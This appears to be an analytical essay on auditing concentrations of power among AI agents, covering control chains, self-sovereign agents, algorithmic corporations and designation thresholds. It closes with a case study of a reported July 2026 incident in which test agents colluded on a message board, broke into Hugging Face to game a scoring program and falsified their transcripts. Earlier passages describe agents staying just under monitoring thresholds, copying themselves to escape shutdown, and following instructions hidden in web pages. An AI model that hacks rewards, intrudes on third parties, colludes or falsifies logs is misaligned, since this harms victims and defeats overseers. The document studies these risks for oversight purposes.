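Suppose H asks C to free up some delivery slots by Friday, and C does so by cancelling a rival's orders. The delivery company could have stopped C but did not know about the cancellations. H's request prompted them, but H could not stop them once C had started.

Control concerns who could have directed, altered or stopped C. Causal contribution concerns whose actions made a difference, which the auditor can investigate by rerunning the task without H's request. Legal responsibility depends on rules that may make someone liable who did little or nothing. For example, employers are often liable for what employees do in the course of their work, even if they didn't order it.

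Arbel, Goldstein and Salib discuss a killing spree by a Walmart employee. They think the company should be liable if a manager ordered or encouraged the killings, or if it could easily have prevented them by choosing or supervising its staff better. Otherwise, holding only the company liable would do little good, because only the employee could have prevented the killings. Likewise, they think holding only the owners of AI agents liable would do little good when the agents act in ways the owners couldn't have foreseen.

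Current law tends to assign responsibility to a person or company. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a Florida case, brought after a teenager's suicide, in which a judge allowed product liability claims to proceed against the developers of a chatbot. The EU AI Act divides duties among the model provider, the provider of the finished system and the *deployer* that uses it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in what these parties know about one another, and that disclosure duties don't solve fragmented responsibility. In the example, the model provider might have legal duties but not know that C exists.

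An auditor should therefore report who held each power and what each party did, and leave liability to a court. Otherwise, readers could take calling the delivery company "the controller" to mean that it is liable, which the auditor hasn't examined.

### When control moves or nobody coordinates

The table of powers describes one moment. Suppose that at 10:20 H gives C a task and a login that expires at 11:00. At 10:40 C starts using the login to cancel orders. When an auditor arrives at noon, C's credentials include no trace of H's login, and the delivery company appears to hold every power that matters.

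To avoid this, the auditor can give each entry in the table a start and end time, and examine who held each power when the harm occurred. The auditor can also check who could have stopped the harm once it began. If the delivery company received an alert at 10:42 and did nothing, it may have allowed another 18 minutes of cancellations before the login expired. Control can also move without a new credential. If C reads a web page on which an outsider has hidden instructions, and follows them, the outsider is assigning C's tasks for as long as C follows those instructions.

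A group with no apparent coordinator may still be under someone's control. The four bakery agents gradually started ordering together without anyone planning it, but the software firm that hosts them could still switch them all off. An auditor should look for a shared host, contractor or instruction file before concluding that nobody is in charge.

If no such party exists, someone may still be able to break up the group. Diverting a week's lorries takes the abilities of agents 1, 2 and 3, so any one of their owners can prevent it by withdrawing their agent. Each owner has something like what merger law calls negative control, but none has positive control. The auditor can use the permission inventory to find the smallest number of owners whose withdrawal would disable the group. When agents coordinate through their surroundings, the operator may have the most useful power. If sellers match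 prices on a public board, for example, the operator could delay the postings or hide individual sellers' prices, although this would also make it harder for buyers to compare prices.

### Chains of sub-agents across firms

Tasks in the marketplace can pass from H to B to F to G. These four agents have different payers, so no single firm can see or stop the whole chain.

Suppose H's owner authorises H to spend £500 on a task. H gives B a digital token that lets B spend £200 of it, and B gives F a token for £50. If each token records which token it came from, an investigator can trace F's purchase back to H's owner. If the system also rejects any token with a higher limit than the one it came from, B can't give F more authority than B has.

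Whether H's owner can stop F depends on what sellers check. If they check the whole chain at each purchase, cancelling H's authority immediately cancels F's. If they check only F's own token, F can keep spending until that token expires, so the owner has far less power to stop F if tokens last a month than if they last ten minutes. The auditor should test this by cancelling a dummy authorisation at the top of the chain and timing how long the agent at the bottom can still use its token.

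The record of who assigned a task ends when a firm in the middle passes on the task without the token. For example, F might ask G for help and pay from its own account. The log would then show an ordinary purchase by F, and only the content of the request would link G's work to H. An operator could make firms responsible for whatever their agents subcontract unless the firms can identify who gave them the task. This would give each firm a reason to keep the record, but it could be harsh on a small firm whose agent received a misleading request.

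### Agents that pay for their own compute

After the July 2026 incident, the policy writer Dean Ball warned in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that agents would eventually become "self-sovereign", meaning that they would pay their own bills and their weights would not be stored in any one place where a person could shut them down. He distinguishes this from going rogue. The July agents acted without permission but still ran on OpenAI's hardware, and an agent with no owner might obey the law.

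Ball takes the idea of a self-sovereign agent from Qu and colleagues, who define it as one that works without real-time human oversight, acquires and spends enough resources to keep itself running, can move or copy itself between providers, and adapts to changing conditions. They describe four levels of independence, and which parties can stop the agent depends on its level.

| Level | What the agent can do | Who can stop it |
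|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools while a sponsor pays | The sponsor |
| 2 | Cover its own costs | The host, however much money the agent has |
| 3 | Start copies of itself with other providers | Several hosts acting together |
| 4 | Also change its own strategies, tools and code | Probably no single organisation |

To reach Level 2, an agent's expected revenue must at least equal its operating costs:

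E[R] ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transaction fees + retries

Suppose an agent earns £90 a week and spends £50 on inference, £10 on tools, £15 on cloud services, £3 on fees and £7 on failed attempts. It has £5 left. If its failures double, it loses £2 a week and eventually stops.

For Level 3, the agent must start copies faster than others remove them. If it starts five a week and hosts remove four, the number of copies grows. This test is rough because removals may not be independent. Copies that run the same code may share a recognisable pattern, and hosts that learned to spot it could remove them all in a day.

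Ball's summary goes further than the paper by describing operational independence as an agent's ability to decide what it wants to do. Qu and colleagues mean only that an agent can carry out tasks without real-time oversight, and they restrict their analysis to agents that keep the high-level goals their developers gave them. A developer could thus have set an agent's goal without being able to change it later. An auditor should record whether the developer set the goal, which may be relevant to liability, and whether the developer can still change it, which determines whether calling them will help.

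#### Following the money

An agent with its own wallet isn't necessarily independent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that a wallet lets an agent make payments without a person's approval, but an operator may still be able to shut down the model or servers the agent relies on. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes secure hardware in which an agent can generate and seal its own keys, so that even the person who deployed the agent can't extract them or sign in its place. But in this arrangement, the principal still holds the owner keys, sets the objective and takes the surplus.

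Qu and colleagues describe three ways to handle money when an agent copies itself. If all the copies share a wallet with the developer, the developer can withdraw the funds and stop them from growing. If each copy has an independent wallet, the developer has neither control nor profit. A two-wallet system falls between these, with each copy keeping what it needs and passing part of any surplus to the developer. Qu and colleagues expect the shared and two-wallet systems to appear before independent wallets because developers earn money from them.

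The two-wallet system could easily mislead an investigator, because the developer might truthfully say that it can't control the agents while receiving a payment from them every week. Tracing the surplus would reveal who benefits, even if that party couldn't stop the agents.

#### What has been observed

In April 2026 Qu and colleagues reported partial examples but no fully self-sovereign agent. Truth Terminal is a chatbot that manages a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Agents on Spore.fun, which launched in 2024, hold their own wallets, issue tokens to raise money and create successor agents. A study cited in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* found that some of these agents survived and others died out. Most systems of this kind depend on a single source of income, usually selling joke cryptocurrencies, so a change in one platform's rules could end them.

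The evidence that agents can earn enough from other work to cover their running costs is weak. One developer claimed that an agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The makers of MiniMax M2.5 put its running cost at about $1 an hour in some configurations, or $168 for a week of continuous use. An agent with that income and those costs would have about $32 left, but the figures come from different systems, so they show only that the margin could be small. Qu and colleagues also cite a 2025 benchmark in which agents completed 2.5% of realistic freelance jobs, though newer agents may do much better.

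Ball thinks the best current systems may already have all four properties, but he offers no test results. He claims that self-sovereign agents are inevitable, partly because people, some of them well-resourced, have told him they intend to release such agents. Their plans are a good reason to prepare for attempts, but they provide little evidence about whether the agents would survive.

Ball opposes banning all self-sovereign agents because a ban would push them towards crime. He would give each one a permanent identifier, let law-abiding agents trade, and freeze the assets of those that commit crimes. Qu and colleagues also suggest making an agent's funds available to courts, while keeping some liability for people who enable or profit from the agent. But they note that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the protocol level. A court would often have to order model providers and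 hosts to refuse the agent's payments instead. An agent that runs an open-weight model with a host in an uncooperative country could escape those orders too.

### Algorithmic corporations

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a new kind of company, the *algorithmic corporation* or A-corp, to make control visible. People would own it and AI agents would run it. It could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was on the public record.

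Suppose the delivery company put C, D and E into one A-corp. It would give the master key to a managing agent, say C, which could issue narrower tokens to the others. C might give D a token to buy up to £500 of storage before Friday. The seller would check D's token against a public registry before accepting the order. If something went wrong, an investigator could trace the token to C's key and from there to the delivery company. Anything an agent did with the A-corp's credentials would legally be the A-corp's own act, so the company couldn't claim that D had exceeded its authority.

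An A-corp's owners would normally have limited liability, so they could lose what they had invested but not their other assets. Courts could hold them personally liable if the A-corp had too little money for its business, if they mixed its funds with their own, or if they used it to hide fraud.

The proposal also addresses thick identity, the problem of sorting agents by their goals. A managing agent that gave the master key to an agent with different goals could lose everything the A-corp owned, so it would have good reason to share control only with agents whose goals matched its own. Managing agents that chose badly would tend to run out of money. No one has tested this economic prediction on real agents.

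Of the powers in the table, an A-corp would reliably show who grants credentials and whose money the agents spend, but not that the contractor writes the prompts or that the hosting firm can switch the agents off. H's tasks would appear only if H's owner and the A-corp recorded them as contracts. The registered owner might also have little day-to-day control, since whoever held the master key could spend all the assets.

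#### Objections and replies

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that registration fees and the need to fund each A-corp would discourage agents from creating them as freely as they now create copies. These costs may rule out millions of A-corps, but the delivery company would need only three to split its 36% share into unremarkable shares of 12%. An auditor could add the shares together if the three A-corps had the same registered owner. If the company paid other people to act as owners, the registry would make the group harder to find.

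Some parties would also prefer not to register. The authors accept that voluntary adoption would fail, because agents may lie, buyers of illegal goods want anonymity, other businesses would rather not examine their customers and suppliers too closely, and accident victims don't choose whom they deal with. They would therefore require agents to present credentials when they transact, and businesses to check them. Lynn LoPucki, a legal scholar who favours banning businesses run by algorithms, worries that such businesses would move to whichever country regulated them least. The reply is that a large country could refuse them access to its markets and compute. This seems plausible for agents that need American customers, but less so for those that need only a server and a cryptocurrency wallet.

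A more serious objection is that an AI might behave well until it had enough money and power to stop cooperating, and an A-corp would help it acquire both. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib answer that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that it is better for the AI to hold them in an A-corp, where a court can confiscate them. They add that other A-corps would have an interest in stopping one that threatened the legal order they profit from. This second reply is weaker because it assumes that the A-corps are independent. If the same hidden group ran many of them, they might help the rogue one.

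Finally, successful A-corps might accumulate so much wealth that people gradually lost control of the economy. The paper argues that someone has to receive the profits from AI, that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and that voters could limit how large A-corps grow. These measures depend on governments remaining willing and able to act against A-corps that may by then be among their largest taxpayers.

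Ball's proposal and the A-corp differ most over agents that have no owner. Ball would give them an identifier and let them trade, while an A-corp must have a human owner. Requiring an owner gives victims someone to sue, but an agent whose owner had died or abandoned it would have no lawful way to operate and might keep operating unlawfully. Allowing ownerless agents would keep more of them on the register, but it could also encourage developers to formally give up ownership while still collecting the profits. Regulators who allowed ownerless agents would therefore have to check who received an agent's profits before accepting that it had no owner.

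## Setting thresholds and deciding whom to designate

Once an auditor has estimated what each agent or group holds, whom it influences, what it can do and who controls it, someone has to decide which ones need extra scrutiny. On the flour website, the operator or a regulator with power over it would decide. In an open environment, a government would probably have to designate the people or firms behind the agents.

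### Choices in designing a threshold

A threshold can be absolute, such as 200 GPU-hours a week, or relative, such as 20% of a marketplace's compute. Agent A, with 240 of the marketplace's 1,000 weekly hours, exceeds both. If the marketplace tripled in size and A stayed the same, A's share would fall to 8%, below the relative threshold, although A could do just as much damage to another company's systems. An absolute threshold becomes too low as compute gets cheaper, and ordinary bakeries might then exceed 200 hours a week.

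US rules for the largest banks use both relative and absolute measures. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to revise those rules, compares a score based on each bank's share of global activity with one that multiplies its activity by fixed coefficients. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the combined relative scores of eight US banks fell by 3%, while their fixed-coefficient scores rose by 18%. The Federal Reserve attributes some of this gap to inflation and economic growth, and proposes to adjust the coefficients every year in line with GDP. Each bank must meet the higher of the two resulting requirements. A marketplace operator could similarly review anyone who exceeds either a relative or an absolute threshold, and update the absolute one every year.

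The absolute threshold should be based on tests of ability where possible. If a group needs about 150 GPU-hours to carry out a dangerous task, a threshold of 200 GPU-hours is too high.

The operator can also look at growth. Suppose B, which has 16% of the compute, grows by 5% a week while everyone else stays the same. It will pass the 20% threshold in the sixth week, and an operator that checks once a year could miss it for another 46 weeks. To prevent this, the operator could schedule an early review of any agent that seems likely to cross the threshold before the next check. But a forecast is a weak basis for designating B, since it might stop growing next week.

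Crossing a threshold can either designate an agent or group automatically or trigger a review. An automatic rule is fast and treats everyone alike, but it ignores anything the threshold doesn't measure. A review can consider those other factors, but it takes longer and gives large customers a chance to lobby. Because agents can act within minutes, it seems sensible to make temporary restrictions automatic and leave designation to people. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic measures that range from slowing particular agents to pausing all non-essential activity, with an analysis of the anomaly before full operation resumes.

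### How the Basel Committee scores banks

The Basel Committee, an international body of central banks and bank supervisors, scores large banks to decide which ones must hold extra capital. Under its rules, *Global systemically important banks*, the scores measure how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. Designating an agent similarly doesn't require evidence that the agent is likely to do harm.

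The score has five categories, each worth 20%. The last column below suggests how an operator might adapt them.

| Category | What the committee measures | Possible equivalent for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | Compute and money |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial institutions, debts to them, and securities issued | Work directed, and payments between agents |
| Substitutability | Payments, assets held for clients, underwriting and trading | What other agents would lose without this one |
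| Complexity | Derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities for trading or sale | Number of hosts, and length of sub-agent chains |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims and liabilities abroad | Activity on other platforms |

For each indicator, the committee divides the bank's amount by the total for all the banks in its sample and multiplies by 10,000, so a bank with 3% of the total gets 300 points. The committee combines the indicator scores within each category, then averages the five category scores. A bank that scored 300, 200, 100, 50 and 150 would get 160 overall. The cut-off is 130, so this bank would need extra capital. The amount rises with each further band of 100 points.

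A score of 130 corresponds to an average share of 1.3%. In the marketplace of eight agents, every agent would exceed a 1.3% threshold, so an operator can't adopt that threshold unchanged.

Supervisors may add a bank that scores below the cut-off. The committee expects this to be rare and requires documented, verifiable reasons. A bank's home supervisor must give a stronger justification for lowering the bank's requirement than for raising it. The committee recalculates the scores every year and reviews the method every three years.

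The committee's cap on the substitutability category would be a mistake for agents. In 2013 the committee found that this category affected the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or asset custody more than it had intended, so it capped the category at 500 points. After averaging, the category can add at most 100 points to a bank's score. The cut-off is 130, so a bank that handled every payment in the world would still need points from another category to reach it. A similar cap could easily exclude the small agent that ranks the flour mills, since it has no other source of power.

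### The EU's threshold for AI models

The EU AI Act has a class for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", and it is presumed to have them if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The provider can contest this presumption by showing that the model's capabilities don't present such a risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

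The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must consider criteria that include the model's number of parameters and the size and quality of its training data (Mishcon de Reya, *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). The Commission expects the models in the systemic-risk class to change over time, because the class is meant to cover the most advanced models of the time (*General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024).

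This combination of a presumption, a right to contest it and a power to add cases would suit agents well. Training compute would be a poor measure for the threshold, because developers use it before any agent starts work, and it doesn't show what the agent later holds. If all eight agents in the marketplace ran on the same model, they would have the same training compute, whether they used 60 GPU-hours a week or 240. If C, D and E switched to a model below the threshold, the presumption would no longer apply to their model, even if they doubled their GPU-hours.

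A threshold of 10²⁵ operations is also too high for this marketplace. If each chip did 10¹⁵ operations a second, the whole marketplace would take about 53 years to reach it.

The Act's duties for this class fall on whoever provides the model. A voluntary code of practice calls for providers to test models with the tools that agents use, and to consider collusion with other AI systems. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone builds the model into a particular agent. They argue that the Act is based on the assumptions that regulators can draw a clear boundary around an AI system when it is deployed and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. Neither assumption fits a group of agents that forms months later.

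### A 20% threshold in the marketplace

Suppose the marketplace operator reviews any agent or group with at least 20% of the compute. If it counts the eight agents separately, it will review only A, but if it first groups C, D and E, it will review them too.

It still misses H. The operator might also account for influence by averaging each holder's share of the compute with the share of the work it directs.

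| | Compute | Work directed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, D and E together | 36% | 18% | 27% |
| A | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| H | 6% | 29.75% | 17.9% |
| B | 16% | 17.25% | 16.6% |
| F | 10% | 7% | 8.5% |
| G | 8% | 4% | 6% |

H still falls below 20%, although it directs more work than anyone else. Averaging lets a low score on one measure offset a high score on another, which makes little sense if either kind of power is dangerous by itself. The result also depends on the weights. H would reach 20% if directed work counted for at least 59% of the score, and C, D and E would fall below 20% if it counted for more than 89%. No one has established the right weights for agents, so an operator could choose weights that include or exclude a particular firm.

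The simplest alternative is to review anyone who reaches 20% on any single measure. This rule catches C, D and E, A and H.

Reviewing every agent that any measure flags leads to more false alarms. Suppose a larger marketplace has 1,000 harmless agents, and each measure wrongly flags 2% of them. One measure would flag 20 harmless agents, while five measures with independent errors would flag about 96. If each review took two days, the operator would spend 192 working days on harmless agents instead of 40. Measures that tend to flag the same agents would add fewer false alarms, but they would also be less likely to find additional powerful agents. If powerful agents are rare, most flags could be wrong, as in the search for hidden groups.

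The rule therefore works better as a trigger for review than as a test for designation. A review might well treat the three cases differently. A deals with no other agent and cannot get more compute, so the operator might only monitor it. H could quickly rent far more compute than it uses now, and several agents would lose work if it stopped. C, D and E together have the largest share of compute, and their single payer could redirect it.

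The evidence for these flags also differs in strength. If the marketplace really uses 1,250 GPU-hours and the missing 250 belong to other agents, A's share of the compute is only 19.2%. H would still direct at least 22.4% of the work even if none of the missing hours were for its tasks and B passed on none of H's work.

### Staying just below the line

Tomašev and colleagues argue that fixed thresholds won't work for long. They cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to manipulate it. Advanced agents would probably learn to stay just under a known limit, for example by spreading out a burst of transactions to avoid triggering a halt. They propose hiding the triggers from participants, continually changing them, and withholding details of how the monitoring works.

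Banks provide evidence that this concern is realistic. The Basel Committee's scores use year-end data. In *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) studied 70 banks from 2010 to 2022 to test whether they cut their activity just before that date. Before the rules took effect, banks close to a threshold behaved much like other banks. Afterwards, they began to cut their year-end derivatives significantly more than the others did. Naylor and colleagues attribute about €30 trillion of year-end reductions to the rules, or around 5% of the global total. They also cite an estimate that three banks avoided designation between 2014 and 2020.

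The Financial Services Forum's *GSIB scores and window dressing* questions the evidence that banks window-dress their scores, but the Forum is a trade body for large banks, which would have to report more data if regulators acted on that evidence.

An agent could easily copy this trick. If the operator measured compute on the last day of each month, A could stop work for that day and resume at midnight.

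The operator can still disclose its threshold. Finadium, a finance research firm, reported that the Federal Reserve has proposed calculating some indicators as averages over the year, and that the Basel Committee has consulted on a similar change. Averaging removes the benefit of a brief cut even if everyone knows the threshold. The Federal Reserve would also use narrower bands, so that a small change in a bank's score has a smaller effect on its capital requirement. An operator could similarly require fuller logs at 10%, a list of sub-agents at 15% and a review at 20%. An agent that stayed at 19.9% would then avoid only the review, instead of all three requirements as it would under a single 20% threshold.

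An agent can stay below a threshold without evasion, by actually reducing its power. If A cut its use to 180 GPU-hours, it would have less compute and its share would fall to about 19%. The Basel Committee wants its rules to encourage this kind of reduction, and publishes its cut-offs partly so that banks can see how their actions affect their scores. An operator should worry more about an agent that keeps the same power while its measured share falls, such as one that moves 60 GPU-hours to an account in another name, a change that averaging wouldn't detect.

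### Public rules and hidden checks

Hidden triggers could help in these cases. Suppose the operator secretly picks a new threshold between 15% and 25% every month, with every value equally likely. An agent that stays at 19% would have a 40% chance of exceeding it in any month, and a 78% chance of doing so at least once in three months.

Keeping the trigger secret has limits, because agents can find it by experiment if the operator reacts visibly. Someone with 20 disposable accounts could send 10 messages a minute from the first, 20 from the second and so on, then see which accounts the operator slows down. Changing the trigger regularly would make the results outdated, but a patient group could repeat the experiment.

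There are also strong reasons to publish the rules. A bakery that doesn't know the limit can't plan around it and may hold back from harmless growth. It also can't show that the operator measured it wrongly, and outsiders can't check whether the operator treats its favourites the same way. The Federal Reserve adopted fixed coefficients partly to make scores more predictable, so that this part of a bank's score would depend only on its own activity.

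A reasonable compromise is to publish the criteria for designation but keep secret which agents the operator will audit and when. Tomašev and colleagues compare their hidden triggers to financial audits, but those audits are arguably closer to this compromise, because accounting standards are public and a company doesn't know which invoices its auditor will check.

Random audits also work against splitting. If the operator audits 5% of accounts every month, a firm with one account has a 5% chance of an audit. A firm that splits its activity among 20 accounts has a 64% chance of at least one audit, and an audit that traces the payer could expose the other accounts. To prevent the operator from targeting rivals and calling the audits random, an outside body could receive a copy of the sampling plan before each month begins.

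The operator may still need some secret triggers for emergencies, such as a sudden burst of payments. These triggers should lead only to brief restrictions, which the operator should explain afterwards.

Designation is more serious, so the affected principal or controller should get written reasons and a chance to appeal to someone who didn't make the decision. The principal or controller might argue that the operator grouped unrelated agents, used the wrong total or overestimated what an agent can do. Under the AI Act, a provider that contests the presumption is expected to produce the evidence, which is fair because the provider knows its model best. A bakery that uses an agent would find it much harder to prove that the agent isn't coordinating with strangers' agents. So if the operator's only evidence of a group is the agents' behaviour, the operator should have to prove that the group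 exists.

During an appeal, the operator could keep duties that are easy to meet, such as extra logging, in force but postpone a cap on compute unless there is evidence of immediate danger. Because some of the evidence in an appeal will concern other firms' agents, an independent reviewer could examine it in full and give the appellant a summary.

### Dangers on the monitor's side

A monitor with enough authority to restrict powerful agents is a valuable target. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a group of agents, could capture the monitoring system, then disable it or use it against others. They want to give several independent bodies the authority to investigate and intervene, and to protect human overseers from manipulation and information overload. They acknowledge that dividing authority conflicts with the need for some central enforcement, and they don't explain in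 detail how to keep the overseers accountable.

Ordinary commercial pressure may be the more immediate problem. If the delivery company behind C, D and E is the marketplace's largest customer, the operator has a good reason to accept the company's excuses. The operator could adopt the Basel Committee's stricter standard for lenient exceptions and have an outside reviewer check any decision that spares a major customer.

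Monitoring agents can also become powerful. An AI agent that can suspend others has unusually valuable permissions, but it may use them only a few times a year, so its logs would look unremarkable. The operator should include its own monitoring agents in the assessment and have someone else review them.

The records used to identify powerful agents can also help people misuse that power. A permission inventory that lists the smallest group able to empty the bakeries' joint account would be very useful to a thief. An operator that runs its own buying agents could use the records to learn which suppliers its competitors depend on. The staff who hold this information should be separate from the commercial team, and the operator should log every search and delete data it no longer needs.

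Monitors tend to find the agents that are easiest to see. Suppose an agent uses 220 of a marketplace's 1,000 GPU-hours, but the records show only half of that. Its share would appear to be 12% instead of 22%. A rival that used 200 GPU-hours and reported them all would appear to have 22% and be the only one designated. The rule would then penalise honest reporting, and more agents might stop reporting honestly.

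The Basel Committee has less trouble with missing records because it expects countries to require banks with exposures above €200 billion to publish all the indicators. An operator without comparable records can direct more of its random audits to poorly recorded activity, and treat a refusal to keep required records as a reason for review. It shouldn't assume that missing records mean an agent is powerful, since a small bakery with bad software may also lack them.

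### What a decision should record

A designation decision should contain enough detail for someone else to check it. Here is what the operator might write about H.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Who is designated | Agent H, with its owner responsible for complying |
| Possible members | C, D and E. The operator has not established whether H belongs to their group or is a customer |
| Criterion | Directs at least 20% of the marketplace's work |
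| Estimate | 29.75%, or 28–37% depending on whose tasks B and F pass on |
| Coverage | Records cover 1,000 of 1,250 GPU-hours. With the rest included, H's share could be 22–50% |
| Control | H's owner sets its goals and can stop it, but cannot stop C once C has accepted a task |
| Evidence against | H uses only 6% of the compute, and its partners might find other work |
| Duties | Keep parent-task records, and report large new assignments within a day |
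| Appeal | To an outside reviewer within 14 days |
| Expiry | After 90 days, unless the operator measures again and renews the decision |

The operator should record the estimate and the range separately, because "29.75%" alone might look exact, and "22–50%" alone wouldn't show which assumptions produced the range. The operator should also record what would change the decision. For H, that might be proof that most of its partners could replace its work within a day.

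An expiry date keeps agents that have shrunk or no longer exist from staying on the list. The Basel Committee's yearly cycle would be too slow for agents that can double their compute in a month, but renewing every decision weekly would leave the operator little time to look for new cases. Ninety days is a starting point, and the operator should reassess sooner if H's owner, model or permissions change.

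H's owner could also try to escape by deleting H and starting a new agent with the same instructions, credentials and customers. The decision should therefore apply to any successor that takes over H's work until the operator has measured the new agent separately.

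## The July 2026 OpenAI agent incident as a test of the methods

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them ended up sharing a message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the attackers were trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could cheat.

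These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They published it on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its technical report.

The usual evidence of a hidden group, such as shared payers and similar behaviour, would have been of little use here because it would also have linked the attackers to thousands of agents that had nothing to do with the attack. Every agent had the same principal, and about 95% of those involved ran on one unreleased research model, with the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

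### Deciding what PHASEONE was

PHASEONE kept appearing in the messages, and the investigators initially thought it referred to a phase of a large project. They didn't learn that it was an agent's name until their third visit to OpenAI, more than two weeks after the first.

In fact, two agents used versions of it. The first started the board and named itself after its task. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first sent it a file of notes, and the second became an important coordinator. Wijk and colleagues count them as two agents, which seems right because the first kept running on its own budget and later tested other agents' discoveries, although the two could be mistaken for one agent with a shared memory.

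Any agent could post on the board under any name, so a name did not prove who had written a message. The investigators trusted the names only after they had enough transcripts to trace messages to the agents that wrote them. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted as another. Agents then began signing messages, and by the end of the day 19 agents had signed 429 messages. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

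The incident involved one principal, two models, and about 1,200 agents on the board. The group that attacked Hugging Face was different from all of these, and it formed within hours. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. An operator that looked for groups once a week could have missed the change.

It is harder to say whether the attackers had common goals. Some agents ran experiments to help others, even though doing so would probably make them fail their own tasks. But an AI system that classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted access to the scoring program or information about it, and only 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. Most may have cooperated only because each wanted the same thing.

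The transcripts also helped distinguish copying from coincidence. Two agents set up personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently without one copying the other. Another agent later inspected an existing mailbox and decided, according to its recorded reasoning, to adopt the idea. An auditor who saw only the messages might have concluded that the idea had spread from the first mailbox to all the others.

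### How complete the records were

The investigators' two main sources were a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each of which recorded one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI initially supplied only about 285 of the transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in.

To check what was missing, the investigators took 15 messages about the attack and looked for the agents that wrote them. They found only three of the writers. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then ran a larger check, which suggested that the transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, which it found with a simple search for agents that had used the board.

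The investigators repeated the test with 100 randomly chosen messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely source for six more, leaving one unexplained. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board. Because some transcripts had gaps, the dataset recorded only a little over 90% of the board's activity.

This test measures coverage of messages, not of agents, so many agents that sent few messages could still be missing. It also can't detect communication through other channels. Agents had used another board about five hours before the main one, and some exchanged files through outside services. Wijk and colleagues think these channels carried a small minority of the relevant communication.

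The copy of the board may also be incomplete, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but found no successful attempt.

The transcripts also didn't give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Such errors matter when an auditor wants to know which of two agents influenced the other.

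### Falsified transcripts

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified entries. Agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts, and wanted to make their cheating look legitimate. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

The true number is probably higher, because the AI system that searched for falsified entries missed several, including some by the agent that had started the board. A more ambitious falsification might also have left no trace, but Wijk and colleagues think this unlikely because they would expect to have found some intermediate cases.

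Small falsifications barely affect a count of 70,000 messages, but they could ruin a conclusion that depends on one transcript. An investigator would have had to check important actions against another party's records, because a tamper-evident log would not have solved this problem. Such a comparison helped identify the attackers in July. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

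OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both could be right if the graders and monitors use a different log, though neither report shows that they do. OpenAI could settle this by comparing the transcripts with the graders' and monitors' logs for the 96 runs.

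### How much the coordinator directed

Outsiders can't rank the agents by compute because OpenAI redacted their budgets, but they can say more about influence. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the second PHASEONE agent sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July as other coordinators became more active.

Its assignments could also reach more agents indirectly, because the agents that received them often passed work on. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine (30%) had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 15% to 49%, which would be about 180 to 590 agents out of 1,200.

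Many agents were already working on the projects that the coordinator organised, so an assignment doesn't show that an agent changed its plans. An effort to learn about the scoring program provides better evidence of the coordinator's influence. That effort had largely died out after the morning of 9 July, and it resumed when the coordinator assigned agents to it and told them to recruit others. This suggests that the coordinator made a difference, although another agent might have revived the work later.

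The coordinator was much less important to the attack itself. It sent some assignments after the attack began, but other agents found the credentials, gained entry and organised most of the work. Of the 100 agents whose reasons the AI system classified, only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. An auditor who ranked agents by their assignments on 9 July would have found an influential agent, but not the ones that led the attack two days later.

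Wijk and colleagues also tried to measure how much each message changed what its readers did. An AI system scored each reading of a message from 1 to 5, and they squared the scores, so that one reading scored 5 counted as much as 25 readings scored 1. This comes closer to measuring influence than counting messages does, but the scores are an AI system's judgements about what caused an agent to act, and the investigators did not rerun the agents without the messages.

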